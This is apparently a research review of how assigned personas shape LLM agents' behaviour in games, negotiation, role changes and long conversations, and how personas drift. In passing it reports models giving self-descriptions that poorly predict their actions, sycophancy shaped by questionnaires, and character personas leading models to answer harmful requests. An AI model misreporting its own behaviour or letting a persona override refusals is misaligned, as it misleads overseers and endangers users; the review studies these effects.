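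Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked models about a particular action in a particular setting, such as whether they intended to "flip cards carefully" in a card game. These questions, based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, are more specific than Big Five items, such as whether the model sees itself as "someone who is cautious". In people, intentions to take a specific action predict behaviour much better than broad traits do. Eleven models answered both kinds of questionnaire and did versions of the same four tasks.

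The Big Five predicted nothing. Only 3 of 88 correlations were significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and only one of those had the expected sign. Specific intentions did much better when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, but some of that success disappeared when the researchers put them in separate conversations:

| Task | Correlation, same conversation | Correlation, separate conversations |
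|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The sycophancy result suggests that the questionnaire acted as a weak instruction. Models tended to adopt the policies in its items after rating them, although nobody had asked them to. Their behaviour changed when the questionnaire was removed. The negative figures for social bias mean that models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid bias gave more stereotyped answers.

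The follow-up also casts doubt on Qwen 235B, the exception in the earlier study. The model's overall correlation between intentions and behaviour was 0.72 when both were measured in the same conversation, but −0.14 when they were measured in separate ones. This makes it hard to trust the model's self-descriptions, although the follow-up didn't repeat the original test, which used the Big Five. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation across separate conversations.

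Kocielnik and colleagues then gave the models 30 different character descriptions. The models' self-reports became more stable from one conversation to the next, but where they had failed to predict a model's behaviour before, they still failed. For honesty, the correlation between self-reports and behaviour fell from 0.53 to 0.38. A persona could change an agent's behaviour considerably and still leave these correlations low if the agent described the change inaccurately.

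### Games in which personality changes the choice

The clearest effects appear in games where two agents can cooperate or betray each other. Hishiki and colleagues gave a crowd of Gemini agents actual numeric personality settings and found a correlation of 0.55 between agreeableness and cooperation. This is stronger than it may look, because few agents had extreme settings, and about two thirds of the agreeableness scores were between 0.34 and 0.66. More neurotic agents cooperated less (−0.23), and more extraverted agents moved around more (0.58).

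The researchers also ran the game without any personality in the prompt. This changed the overall level of cooperation drastically:

| Past encounters in the prompt, per neighbour | Cooperation with personality scores | Cooperation without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 96% |
| 1 | 26% | 83% |
| 2 | 14% | 75% |
| 3 | 8% | 51% |

The agents' personality scores averaged out to those of a typical human, but these agents cooperated far less than agents with no assigned personality, so a middle setting isn't the same as no setting. Part of the difference probably comes from how agents react to each other. Once a few disagreeable or anxious agents defect, the others have those defections in their records and start to defect too. This can't happen in the same way when agents have no record of the past, and in that case the gap was only six points.

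Qiu (2025), in *NetworkGames*, found an even larger effect with prose descriptions based on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, which sorts people into sixteen types using four letters, each with two options. One letter separates Thinking types, who put logic first, from Feeling types, who put people first. Each pairing of types, including each type with itself, played a 20-round Prisoner's Dilemma ten times. With Llama 3.2 3B, Feeling types cooperated in 76 per cent of rounds and Thinking types in 22 per cent. The other three letters made little or no difference.

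The prompts made this fairly easy. Several of the Feeling descriptions include the line "Value harmony and cooperation", and every description ends with an instruction to make game decisions based on these traits. But when Qiu removed the descriptions and left only the name of the type, the behaviour became slightly more polarised, so the effect didn't depend on the word "cooperation". The models had apparently learned the stereotypes during training. Agents with no assigned personality also cooperated more with some opponents simply because those opponents were labelled Feeling.

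These effects can spread to agents without the persona. Qiu put fifty agents in a network and gave the five best-connected a cooperative personality. Cooperation across the network rose from 44 to 68 per cent, although with other random starting points the rise was sometimes only 6 to 14 points. When the same five positions had a hard-headed "Commander" personality instead, cooperation fell to 28 per cent.

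Other models responded differently to the same descriptions. With Gemma 3 4B, Feeling types cooperated 58 per cent of the time and Thinking types 2 per cent. A small Qwen 2.5 model showed a weaker difference in the same direction.

Differences between models mattered just as much in a conversational game. Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, gave agents one of 20 backstories, including a forgiving psychology student and a car salesman who always thinks of his own profit. A language model sorted the characters by Big Five traits only afterwards. In each of 15 rounds, the agent chatted in Portuguese with a partner that ran on GPT-4.1 mini, and then both chose to split the points or steal them. If both split, each got 3 points, and if both stole, each got 1. If only one stole, that player got 5 and the other got nothing.

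Both players split in about 74 per cent of rounds. Warm and dutiful characters cooperated most consistently, while the coolly analytical ones were the most likely to steal from a partner who had split. That last finding is weak because there were only two analytical characters. Two of the four models, Phi-4 and Ministral 3, cooperated almost uniformly, even though nine of the twenty characters had low agreeableness. Most of the variety came from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The agents also had little reason to retaliate, because their partner was cooperative and had no fixed strategy.

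Leon and colleagues also summarise an experiment by Sakai and colleagues (2026), in which GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with induced Big Five personalities. Agreeableness could produce cooperation in all three models, which raises the concern that other players could exploit agreeable agents.

A persona can also affect human partners. In *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 42 people played games with five GPT-4o agents, each prompted to be extremely high in one trait. People cooperated with the agreeable agent in 71 per cent of rounds and with the extraverted agent in 55 per cent.

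The effects on negotiation are less clear. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), highly agreeable agents reached agreement in 20 per cent of refund disputes, while agents low in extraversion or neuroticism did so in about 10 per cent. The differences were larger in a group survival exercise where agents had to agree on a ranking. Highly agreeable agents reached consensus 90 per cent of the time and disagreeable ones 70 per cent, and high extraversion raised the rate from 40 to 80 per cent.

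| Game | How the prompt gave the personality | Models | Effect on choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma in a moving crowd (Hishiki and colleagues) | Five numbers from 0 to 1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Agreeableness correlated with cooperation at 0.55 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in pairs (Qiu) | Named type with a prose description | Llama 3.2 3B | 76% cooperation for Feeling types, 22% for Thinking types |
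| The same (Qiu) | The same | Gemma 3 4B | 58% and 2% |
| Split or Steal (Leon and colleagues) | Prose backstory | Phi-4, Ministral 3 | Almost uniform cooperation |
| The same (Leon and colleagues) | The same | Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 | More varied choices |

### Asking for boldness directly

*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) compared broad traits with more specific descriptions in the same task. The agents, which ran on Llama 3.3 70B, searched for food at one of nine locations. Location 1 was worth 1 point, location 2 was worth 4, and so on up to location 9, which was next to a predator and worth 81. Agents lost 10 points when attacked, and had to learn from experience how likely an attack was at each location.

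The researchers summarised each agent's attitude to risk in one number, θ, by fitting this formula to its choices:

value of a location = V × r^θ − (1 − V) × 10^θ,

where r is the reward and V is the agent's estimated chance of escaping attack. At θ = 1, the agent weighs points at face value, so a reward of 25 counts 2.5 times as much as the loss of 10. At θ = 0.33 it counts only about 1.35 times as much, which makes the agent cautious, and at 1.4 it counts 3.6 times as much. At zero, every reward looks the same and only safety matters.

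To create different attitudes, Okada and colleagues wrote short texts about what the agent believes and intends when a choice involves risk. None of them mentioned the food, the locations or the predator. Fifty agents received each text. Five of the texts form a ladder from cautious to bold:

| What the persona text tells the agent | Average θ |
|---|---|
| Avoiding risk is wise; take the safe, sure option | 0.00 |
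| Risk-taking is generally unwise; lean toward the safer option | 0.00 |
| Weigh risk and safety about equally | 0.70 |
| Risk-taking is generally worthwhile; lean toward the bolder option | 1.40 |
| Risks are worthwhile; go for the bold, high-reward option | 1.46 |

A few sentences in the prompt changed behaviour greatly. Agents given either of the cautious texts chose location 1 on every trial. But behaviour did not change evenly across the steps. The first two steps produced identical results and the last two nearly identical ones, so there were roughly three distinct levels of behaviour rather than a gradual change.

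The wording of a persona also didn't reliably predict how agents behaved. A separate text told agents to seek the highest average payoff and weigh gains and losses evenly, which describes someone with a θ of 1. Agents given this text had an average θ of 0.33, and the researchers ended up using it as their "averse" persona. The text about weighing risk and safety equally gave 0.70, close to the 0.65 of agents with no persona.

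In a pilot with five levels and ten agents per level, Okada and colleagues compared their chosen texts with two other ways of setting risk attitudes: plain labels, such as "You are a moderately risk-tolerant person", and statements in the style of the Big Five. The average θ ranged from 0.00 to about 1.35 with both the chosen texts and the plain labels, but only from 0.07 to 0.92 with the Big Five statements. The Big Five statements still put agents in roughly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but even the boldest group stayed slightly on the cautious side of 1.

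The researchers also rejected the Big Five statements because the statements shifted two parameters that describe how agents learn, including the learning rate. This is weaker evidence against broad traits, because both parameters shifted under all three methods, and the learning rate varied less with the Big Five (0.59 to 1.00) than with the chosen texts (0.10 to 0.73). Some of the shift may also come from the fitting method, since an agent that never leaves location 1 shows hardly any learning to measure.

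The main experiment put 800 agents into pairs. Each agent chose a location, and the pair went to the midpoint and shared the outcome. The agents' personas affected how much risk they took. When alone, the "risky" agents had chosen location 7.2 on average and the "averse" ones 3.1, and this difference carried over into the pairs, though both partners moved toward each other. People also compromise in this game, but they do it by responding to each other's moves, which the agents did not detectably do. The averse agents also moved further toward their partners than the risky ones did, the reverse of what happens with people.

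After each round, the agents divided the credit or blame between themselves and their partner. They chose an even split 74 per cent of the time. Once the researchers controlled for the distance between partners, these judgements were not significantly related to how much weight an agent gave its partner, so the agents' statements were again a poor guide to their choices.

### Why some settings work and others don't

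The explanation with the most direct support is that a prompt works better when it names the kind of choice the agent will face. In their pilot, Okada and colleagues kept the model and task the same and changed only the type of description. Naming risk produced a wider range of behaviour than describing broad traits. Spelling out what the agent intends to do added nothing over a simple risk label, so the subject of the description seems to matter more than its detail. However, the pilot used one model, one task and few agents, and nobody has yet repeated it with numeric settings.

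This explanation also fits the contrast between the games and the tasks used by Han and colleagues. Standard definitions of agreeableness include cooperation, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the agent picks between options called "cooperate" and "defect". Getting from agreeableness to a changed answer on a moral dilemma takes several more steps. But these experiments used different models and prompts, so the comparison isn't a controlled test. The option names could account for much of the effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, just as "talkative" in a prompt can produce the right answer to a questionnaire item about being talkative. Researchers could test this by renaming the options "A" and "B". The foraging task shows that matching words aren't always necessary, since its options were numbered locations.

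A second possibility is that agents act on a trait only when something reminds them of it. Qiu's prompts tell the agent to use its personality in the game, and the prompts in Zhang and colleagues' study tell agents to show their trait in both dialogue and decisions. Hishiki and colleagues ask for a short reason that refers to the agent's personality and past interactions, and one of their agents explained, "Given my high neuroticism, I am anxious about being exploited." In the closest thing to a test, Kocielnik and colleagues compared shared and separate conversations and found that removing the questionnaire removed the link with sycophancy. However, their experiment varied whether a stated intention was visible, not whether the agent had a reminder to use its persona. Reminders also aren't essential, since the foraging agents had none and their personas still had large effects.

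The model's default behaviour probably matters too. *When Does Personality Composition Matter for Multi-Agent LLM Teams?* (2026) reports that adjectives for low agreeableness, such as "cold" and "harsh", had large effects on teams of agents, while adjectives for high agreeableness did not. The paper's explanation is that training already makes models cooperative, which leaves little room to increase the trait. If that is right, Han and colleagues may have found so little because they only tried to make agreeable models more agreeable. A cold, contrary persona might have changed the sycophancy scores much more.

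Runs without a persona give this idea some support. Gemini cooperated by default in the crowd game, and adding personalities reduced cooperation. In Qiu's game, by contrast, Llama 3.2 3B cooperated only 7 per cent of the time without a persona, and even the Thinking types cooperated more than that. The same trait can therefore appear to have a large effect or none, depending on the model's default behaviour.

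However, having room to change isn't enough by itself. Phi-4 and Ministral 3 could have stolen much more often, and several of their characters had a motive to, but they kept splitting. Some defaults may be harder to shift. None of these experiments varied only the strength of the default, which would require giving the same personas to versions of one model with more and less training in cooperation. Developers can run a simpler check on their own agents by measuring the behaviour with no persona and then with the trait set low and high. If only the low setting changes the behaviour, the default was probably near the high end of the trait.

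## The same persona across roles, places and tasks

An agent that cooperates more in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its agreeableness setting is raised won't necessarily be easier to deal with at a refund desk. Most experiments so far have tested each persona in one task, but developers often use the same persona file for several. When researchers change the role, the place or the task, some traits keep their effect and others largely lose it. In these tests, the situation often matters more than the persona.

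### Separating the persona from the situation

To test cross-situation consistency, researchers put each persona, with its wording unchanged, into several situations and run every combination many times. They can then divide the variation in the results into the average effects of persona and situation, the interaction between the two, and chance variation between runs of the same combination. The interaction is the extent to which a persona's effect depends on the situation.

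The shop's agent from the earlier example now has a third job, arranging staff shifts. The table gives new invented figures for the percentage of requests it grants, averaged over so many runs that chance hardly matters.

| Agreeableness setting | Late returns | Supplier bargaining | Shift swaps | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| 80 | 70 | 10 | 70 | 50 |
| Difference | +40 | −10 | +30 | +20 |

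On average, the higher agreeableness setting raises the rate of granted requests by 20 points. In supplier bargaining, however, the agent with the higher setting grants fewer requests than the one with the lower setting.

The agent grants 40 per cent of requests on average. The dial moves that rate down or up by 10 points, and the three jobs move it by +10, −25 and +15. If these effects simply added up, the agent set to 80 would grant 40 + 10 − 25 = 25 per cent of suppliers' requests. It grants 10 per cent, and the 15-point difference is the interaction between dial and job. Squaring each effect and summing over the six cells gives 600 for the dial, 1,900 for the job and 700 for the interaction, a total of 3,200. The dial accounts for 19 per cent of the variation, the job for 59 per cent and the interaction for 22 per cent.

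The job's large share is not a defect in itself. The interaction between the job and the personality setting is worrying, but it doesn't always mean that the setting's effect reverses. It would also appear if the setting added 40 points in one job and 10 in the others.

These shares depend heavily on what the researchers choose to vary. In *Stable Personas* (2026), which prompted models to show different levels of ADHD symptoms, the persona accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in self-reports and 90 per cent in observers' ratings. But the experiment varied only the model and the wording of the prompt, and kept the situation the same. In *Measure what Matters* (2025), which used situational judgment tests that ask for a response to a described scenario, the scenario accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation and the persona for less than 4 per cent. The remaining 57 per cent includes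 both chance and the interaction between persona and scenario, so the persona may have mattered more than its share suggests.

### Places and life events

*PTCBENCH* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models a Big Five questionnaire that scores each trait out of 60. Each model was then told that it had been in a certain place for a while and was going through a certain event, and it took the questionnaire again. The six places included a bar, a campus and a workplace, and the six events included marriage, divorce and job loss. Most of these tests assigned no traits in the prompt, so they measured the models' default personas.

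| System | Changes described in the paper, in points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | New relationship or marriage: extraversion up by as much as 9.3, agreeableness up by about 5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Divorce: extraversion down 10.3, agreeableness down 5.6, neuroticism up 11.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Bad events: conscientiousness and agreeableness down by more than 12, neuroticism up by more than 14 |
| GPT-OSS-120b | Bad events: neuroticism up by as much as 17.9 |
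| CAMEL, an agent framework | Most places: conscientiousness and extraversion down by 4 to 6 |
| AutoGen, an agent framework | Job loss or graduation: conscientiousness down by 16 to 18 |

CAMEL and AutoGen both ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the software around a model may affect its stability as much as the model does.

The comparison with people is much less reliable. The paper's text says Claude's conscientiousness fell sharply after bad events, but the table of standardised effects shows a slight rise after divorce. Apart from rounding, all thirty of Claude's figures in that table equal the human figures multiplied by a constant for each trait, such as 1.3 for openness and 1.5 for extraversion. The GPT-OSS-120b figures do the same with larger constants. Independent measurements would almost never produce this pattern, so neither set of figures is usable evidence of how the models compare with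 people.

For the other two models, the average standardised change after a life event was 0.9 to 6.3 for Gemini and 0.3 to 1.5 for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 0.05 to 0.11 for people. Yu and colleagues conclude that models overreact, but a standardised change is the change in score divided by the spread of scores. People differ a lot from one another, while one model's repeated answers to the same prompt tend to be very similar, so a modest shift can look enormous. Gemini's extraversion, for example, fell by 18.5 standard deviations after a divorce. In the tables for places, the average change was larger for people, at 0.3 to 0.8, than for any model, at less than 0.1.

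In a smaller test that is more useful to developers, researchers gave GPT-4o-mini personalities with each trait set to low, medium or high, roughly 10, 30 or 50 out of 60. Agents with high neuroticism scored 55.1, and those with low neuroticism scored 13.5. A divorce lowered the high score by 2.7 points and raised the low score by 6.2, narrowing the gap from 41.6 points to 32.8. For conscientiousness, the gap was 28.6 points, and no place narrowed it by more than 3. The situations pulled the scores toward the middle but did not come close to reversing their order.

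The prompt told the model to "immerse yourself fully in this situation", which probably encouraged change. But it also included the model's earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, which may have discouraged change. These results are all self-reports, so they don't show whether the models' behaviour would change.

### Roles and tone of voice

In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) measured personality in conversations instead of questionnaires. GPT-5.2 played a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. Its prompt either assigned no personality or used adjectives to describe one high trait, such as "anxious" and "tense" for neuroticism. Some prompts also asked it to be as emotional or as rational as possible. The researchers generated 20 conversations for each of the 54 combinations of role,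 personality and style, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the agent's traits from what it said.

For each trait, the researchers compared conversations with and without that trait in the prompt. The table shows their estimates of how much of the variation in the ratings came from each source when the prompt didn't specify a tone.

| Trait | Trait in the prompt | Role | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 92.6% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
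| Extraversion | 29.1% | 24.5% | 0.0% |
| Openness | 25.4% | 42.4% | 12.2% |
| Conscientiousness | 13.4% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Agreeableness | 5.3% | 7.7% | 1.9% |

Neuroticism stayed almost the same when the role changed. The role affected how extraverted the agent seemed, but the prompt added about the same amount of extraversion in every role, which is closer to what most developers would want. The role influenced openness more than the prompt did, perhaps because a conversation about buying a microwave offers few chances to be imaginative. The effect of the conscientiousness prompt depended mostly on the agent's role. Agreeableness hardly responded to either the role or the prompt, which would make sense if the model was agreeable by default.

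The salesperson role flattened personality the most. Salespeople with different traits came across as much alike, except for the neurotic ones.

Among chat partners, the instruction to be emotional or rational accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in conscientiousness, compared with 7 per cent for the trait description. For agreeableness, the figures were 45 and 10 per cent. Rational agents seemed more conscientious and emotional ones more agreeable. A line about tone elsewhere in a system prompt could therefore change an agent's apparent personality more than the trait description does.

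These ratings are a language model's impressions of how agents talk. A second model's ratings correlated with the first's at 0.90 for neuroticism but only 0.50 for agreeableness. The experiment also had no low settings, so it can't show whether agents with a high setting for a trait would score above agents with a low setting in each role.

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* tested low and high settings in refund disputes and a group ranking exercise, and measured how much agents conceded as well as what they said. Agreeable agents conceded more in both tasks. By the end of the disputes, agreeable buyers had given up more than 40 per cent of the refund they first demanded, while disagreeable buyers had given up less than 10 per cent. In the ranking exercise, agreeable agents moved more than twice as far from their original rankings as disagreeable ones.

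The effect of neuroticism changed direction between tasks. Anxious agents reached agreement more often than calm ones in the ranking exercise (90 against 30 per cent) but less often in the disputes (0 against 10 per cent). The second difference is weak evidence. The rates are all multiples of ten, and if that means each condition had ten conversations, the difference is only one conversation.

### Doing the same thing again

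In *Are Economists Always More Introverted?*, Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens (2025) compared several kinds of persona. They told five open models to be happy or sad, or to have one of six occupations, a certain combination of Big Five traits or certain political views. The models then answered surveys, wrote essays and Facebook posts, and chatted, with five runs of each task. The surveys had their own scoring rules, and GPT-4o labelled the other responses, for example as introverted or extraverted.

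The researchers measured consistency with normalised entropy:

entropy = −Σ p log p / log n,

where p is the share of responses with a given label and n is the number of possible labels. It is 0 if every response gets the same label and 1 if the labels split evenly. A 90–10 split between two labels gives 0.47. Averaged over the five models, entropy was 0.12 for happiness, 0.29 for occupation, 0.33 for personality and 0.48 for politics.

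Personality labels were steadier when the prompt assigned only an occupation (0.22) than when it assigned a personality. The models were conscientious, agreeable and open by default, and they struggled to stay antagonistic or careless. Entropy can therefore be low because a model has kept its default persona.

The models were most consistent in surveys, essays and social media posts, and less so in chat. In chat, the traits in the persona were not significantly more consistent than the traits it left out. Some of the inconsistency in chat reflects the scoring, which counted neutral answers as inconsistent. For example, an agent with firm political views has little reason to mention them when asked what music it likes, so its answer may be scored as inconsistent.

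Reusens and colleagues calculated entropy separately for each type of task and then averaged the results, so the measure mostly shows whether an agent repeats its behavior within one type of task, not whether it is consistent across tasks. An agent that was introverted in every survey and extraverted in every essay would get a perfect score of 0.

An app-testing experiment found very high repeatability. In *Towards Automated Crowdsourced Testing via Personified-LLM*, Yu, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave agents nine personas based on how human testers explore phone apps. One persona works through an app in order, concentrates on text fields and enters invalid values. Each agent did one task five times in each of 15 apps. The researchers turned the agents' actions into short phrases such as "click save button" and calculated the similarity between whole sequences.

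Runs with the same persona often had a similarity near or above 0.9, compared with 0.31 to 0.7 for agents without a persona. Two personas that shared an orderly mindset but differed in strategy and typing habits had similarities of only 0.27 to 0.67 on the same task, so the task alone doesn't explain why runs with the same persona were so similar.

However, each of these comparisons was within a single task. If the shop's agent granted exactly 70 per cent of late returns and exactly 10 per cent of suppliers' requests in every test, it would be perfectly repeatable in both jobs, but the personality setting would still have the opposite of its intended effect in one of them. There is some sign that the app-testing personas carried over, since in several apps those that focused on text fields produced many more useful text entries than the agent without a persona.

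In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of agents at work, covering 80 models and 12 kinds of task, and measured 318 features of what the agents did and wrote. For 179 features, differences between models were repeatable within a task. Only 118 of these also held across tasks, even though the researchers required an average correlation of just 0.3. The study compared models rather than personas, but it shows that behaviour can be consistent within a task without being consistent across tasks.

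### When variation is a fault

*Personality Expression Across Contexts* interprets its results as adaptation, because the agents' behaviour shifted coherently and in ways that fitted each task's goals. But coherence is a weak standard. An agent that reliably became rude whenever a customer complained would also meet it, even though a shop would want to fix that behaviour.

Too little variation is also a fault. People's behaviour varies a lot between occasions, but an analysis of Reddit posts cited in *Personas Are Not People* (2026) found that models with personas did not follow these changes. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) calls models "state-blind" and criticises persona research for treating a person's profile as fixed.

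Changing only details that shouldn't matter is one way to tell a fault from an adaptation. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) put the same decision problem into different stories. Agents talked to people more in medical stories, read more documents in IT stories and ran more diagnostic tests in crime stories. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation as the persona did. Since the available actions and the structure of the problem stayed the same, these differences are hard to defend as good judgement and look more like habits that the models picked up from similar stories in their training data.

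A real change of role is harder to judge, because the agent's duties change too. In the invented shop, a purchasing agent that is generous to suppliers costs the shop money. The owner might therefore want the reversal at the purchasing desk, or it might be an accident. "Agreeableness 80" doesn't settle which, because it doesn't specify whom the agent should be agreeable to. To avoid arguing about it afterwards, developers can write down before the test which setting should make the agent grant more requests in each job, and where the two settings should produce the same behavior.

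More specific wording helps a persona carry over. In *The Story Shapes the Agent*, agents behaved more consistently from story to story when their personas used more concrete action words, such as "prefers conversation" in a task where talking was one of the options. This fits the app-testing results, where the personas also described concrete habits. But a concrete habit can also carry over where it does harm. An agent told to "grant requests whenever possible" might be as generous to suppliers as to customers.

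## Persona drift in long conversations and coding sessions

The tests described so far put one persona into several jobs, but an agent can also change within a single job as the conversation gets longer. Researchers have looked for such changes in chats of a few exchanges, chats of a hundred exchanges and coding sessions with thousands of steps. They usually find some, but they use "persona drift" to mean two different things, and hardly any of them set the personality with a number.

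### Losing a persona and leaving the default

An agent's behaviour can drift toward the model's default or away from it. Suppose the shop sets an agent to "agreeableness 20", and it starts the day by turning down most requests. Fifty messages later, it has lost its assigned persona and is as accommodating as an agent with no setting. A second agent, which has no personality setting, drifts away from the default. When asked about its favourite music in the morning, it explains that an AI has no favourites, but after a long debugging session it names a band.

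Evidence of one change isn't evidence of the other, and a remedy for one can make the other worse. Holding a model close to its default would keep the second agent steady, but it would also remove the effect of the first agent's setting. The loss of a persona can also go unnoticed. If a model is agreeable by default, an agreeableness setting of 80 could stop working and the agent would behave much as before.

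### What can pass for drift

Researchers most often measure drift by asking the agent the same question at several points and comparing the answers. Since a question about personality could influence what follows, they usually ask it in a copy of the conversation up to that point, then discard the copy and continue the original.

Asking an agent directly about a trait can miss drift, because the question makes the persona description, which is still in the prompt, relevant again. The agent may then describe itself correctly even after its ordinary conversation has stopped showing the trait. In *Stable Personas*, agents playing people with strong ADHD symptoms rated themselves at 28.2 out of 36 after six turns and 28.4 after eighteen. Language models that read the conversations rated the same agents at 17.5 and then 14.0. Self-reports can also drift. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients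 with LLMs* (2026), four of five models reported increasingly severe symptoms over nine exchanges of neutral conversation, mainly on questions about dietary restraint.

Judges who read the conversation have a different problem, because they can only rate what comes up. Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, had five models play students with ADHD symptoms. In one version, the student chatted freely with a friend about the school day, and ratings of high-symptom students fell by 4.0 points between the first three exchanges and the last three. In the other, fixed questions covered lectures, group work and homework in turn, and the ratings fell by only 0.1. Much of the drop in the free conversations may therefore have come from a change of subject, since a student who has moved on to weekend plans has few chances to mention losing track of a lecture.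 The fixed questions may also have worked as reminders, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the persona the models lost.

A third method needs no judge. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Luo and Laban (2026), in *SPASM*, asked simulated clients about their concerns, emotions and motivation before a conversation and again at intervals during it. They then calculated

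drift at turn t = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(answer at turn t)),

where E is the embedding and the cosine is 1 if two lists point in the same direction. This picks up any change in meaning, including changes that fit the character. If a worried client calms down after good advice, the drift score goes up even though a real client might have done the same.

Researchers can also examine the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. These don't depend on a judge's opinion, but they reflect the subject of the conversation as well as the persona.

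### Assigned personas fade toward the default

Much of the later work builds on *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers wrote 100 system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", each with a probe question and a short program that scored the answer from 0 to 1. Only some of the prompts described a character. Two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, each with its own prompt, then talked to each other. Across 200 conversations, the agents followed their own instructions less and less within eight rounds and gradually began to follow their partner's.

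Li and colleagues suspected the attention mechanism. When a model produces the next token (a word or part of a word), it gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The share that goes to the system prompt is

π(t) = the sum of the weights on the system prompt's tokens.

In the smaller LLaMA2-7B, the prompt's measured share of attention stayed almost flat while the agent was writing and dropped sharply from one turn to the next. Conversation length alone doesn't account for this pattern. If the model spread its attention evenly, a 100-token prompt's share would fall gradually, from 10 per cent at 1,000 tokens to 1 per cent at 10,000.

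Drift and falling attention occurred together, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. Li and colleagues also built a method that gives the system prompt extra attention. It offered a better trade-off between stability and general performance than two alternatives, one of which repeated the prompt before each user message. That result fits their explanation that falling attention causes drift, but extra attention could strengthen an instruction even if something else had weakened it.

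Eight rounds with a 2023 model is limited evidence about current agents. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven newer models with eight fictional characters (including HAL 9000 and Michael Scott) in conversations of more than 100 rounds. They cut each conversation at ten points and asked test questions after each cut. Half of the conversations were interviews about the character. The other half consisted of ordinary requests from real users, such as a shortbread recipe or a four-day trip to Lyon.

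In both kinds of conversation, the models' Big Five scores moved away from those of the assigned character and toward those of the same model without a persona. The researchers also found 41 per cent fewer combinations of words that distinguished a model in character from the same model out of character at the end than at the start. None of the conversations came close to filling the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in), so the persona description remained in it throughout. Larger models lost less of the character, but even the largest lost some.

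Fidelity within the dialogue fell faster when users asked for help with tasks than when they interviewed the character. This is a problem for developers because most agents spend their time on tasks. The drift also had a benefit, because models in character answered more harmful requests than models without a persona at the start but refused nearly as often by the end. Gemma 3 27B, playing the vampire Lestat, at first stayed in character and answered a question about hurting someone, but refused it after 102 rounds.

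Some apparent drift comes from the software around the model. When two models talk to each other, a program labels each earlier message with its speaker. If the labels are ambiguous, an agent may imitate its partner's lines. Luo and Laban compared a standard message history with one that marked every message as either the agent's own or its partner's. With the standard history, human raters found that an agent had slipped into its partner's role in 9 to 82 per cent of conversations, depending on the pair of models. With the new labels they found no such cases, although a language model acting as judge still flagged between 3 and 24 per cent. Answers about emotions also drifted less in all three models tested, but answers about motivation improved clearly only in GPT-4o-mini.

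### Do reminders help?

The obvious remedy for drift is to repeat the persona. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) compared what to repeat and when, in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns with four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. The agents again played students with ADHD symptoms talking to a friend. Every four turns, four language models rated the symptoms on a scale from 0 to 54. Some agents got reminders on a fixed schedule, and others only when their ratings had drifted too far from the start.

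| Reminder | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the rate of decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two general sentences, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Two general sentences, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Whole persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Whole persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| New instruction on what to correct, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

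(The last column covers the period after the second rating, when reminders could first have an effect.)

Reminding the agents only after they drifted had no clear overall advantage over reminding them on a fixed schedule. They drifted so often that it didn't save many reminders. The effect of a reminder wore off quickly. Each one stayed in the prompt for a single reply. On the fixed schedule, ratings barely changed over intervals with a reminder but fell by about five points over intervals without one. Some of that fall happened in the opening turns, before any reminder was due.

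The tailored instruction did far better, but its advantage is hard to interpret. A separate model wrote it using the agent's scores on the same 18 symptoms that the judges rated, with a target for each. An agent that follows such advice will mention the symptoms the judges are looking for, so the instruction comes close to coaching it for the test. The conversations were also free-ranging, so part of the decline in every group may again be a change of subject. Developers can reasonably conclude that repeating the whole persona every few turns slows the fading but doesn't stop it.

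### Coding sessions and the trained default

All of these agents were assigned a persona. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) assigned none and tested whether models drifted from their trained default, a helpful programming assistant, during long coding sessions.

Twenty-nine people donated 57 real sessions from Claude Code and Codex CLI, two programs in which a model reads, edits and runs code. The sessions, a few of which were writing work, ranged from 28 to 2,484 user turns. They included 169 compactions, in which the program condenses the older part of the conversation to free up space.

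The researchers copied a session at a chosen point, told the model to set the coding aside, asked it one personal question and discarded the copy. Of their 25 questions, the main analysis used five about coding, such as "What's your favorite programming language and why?" Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer from 0 to 3. An answer that disclaimed preferences, as the model would in a fresh chat, could score 3, and one that simply chose Python could score 0.

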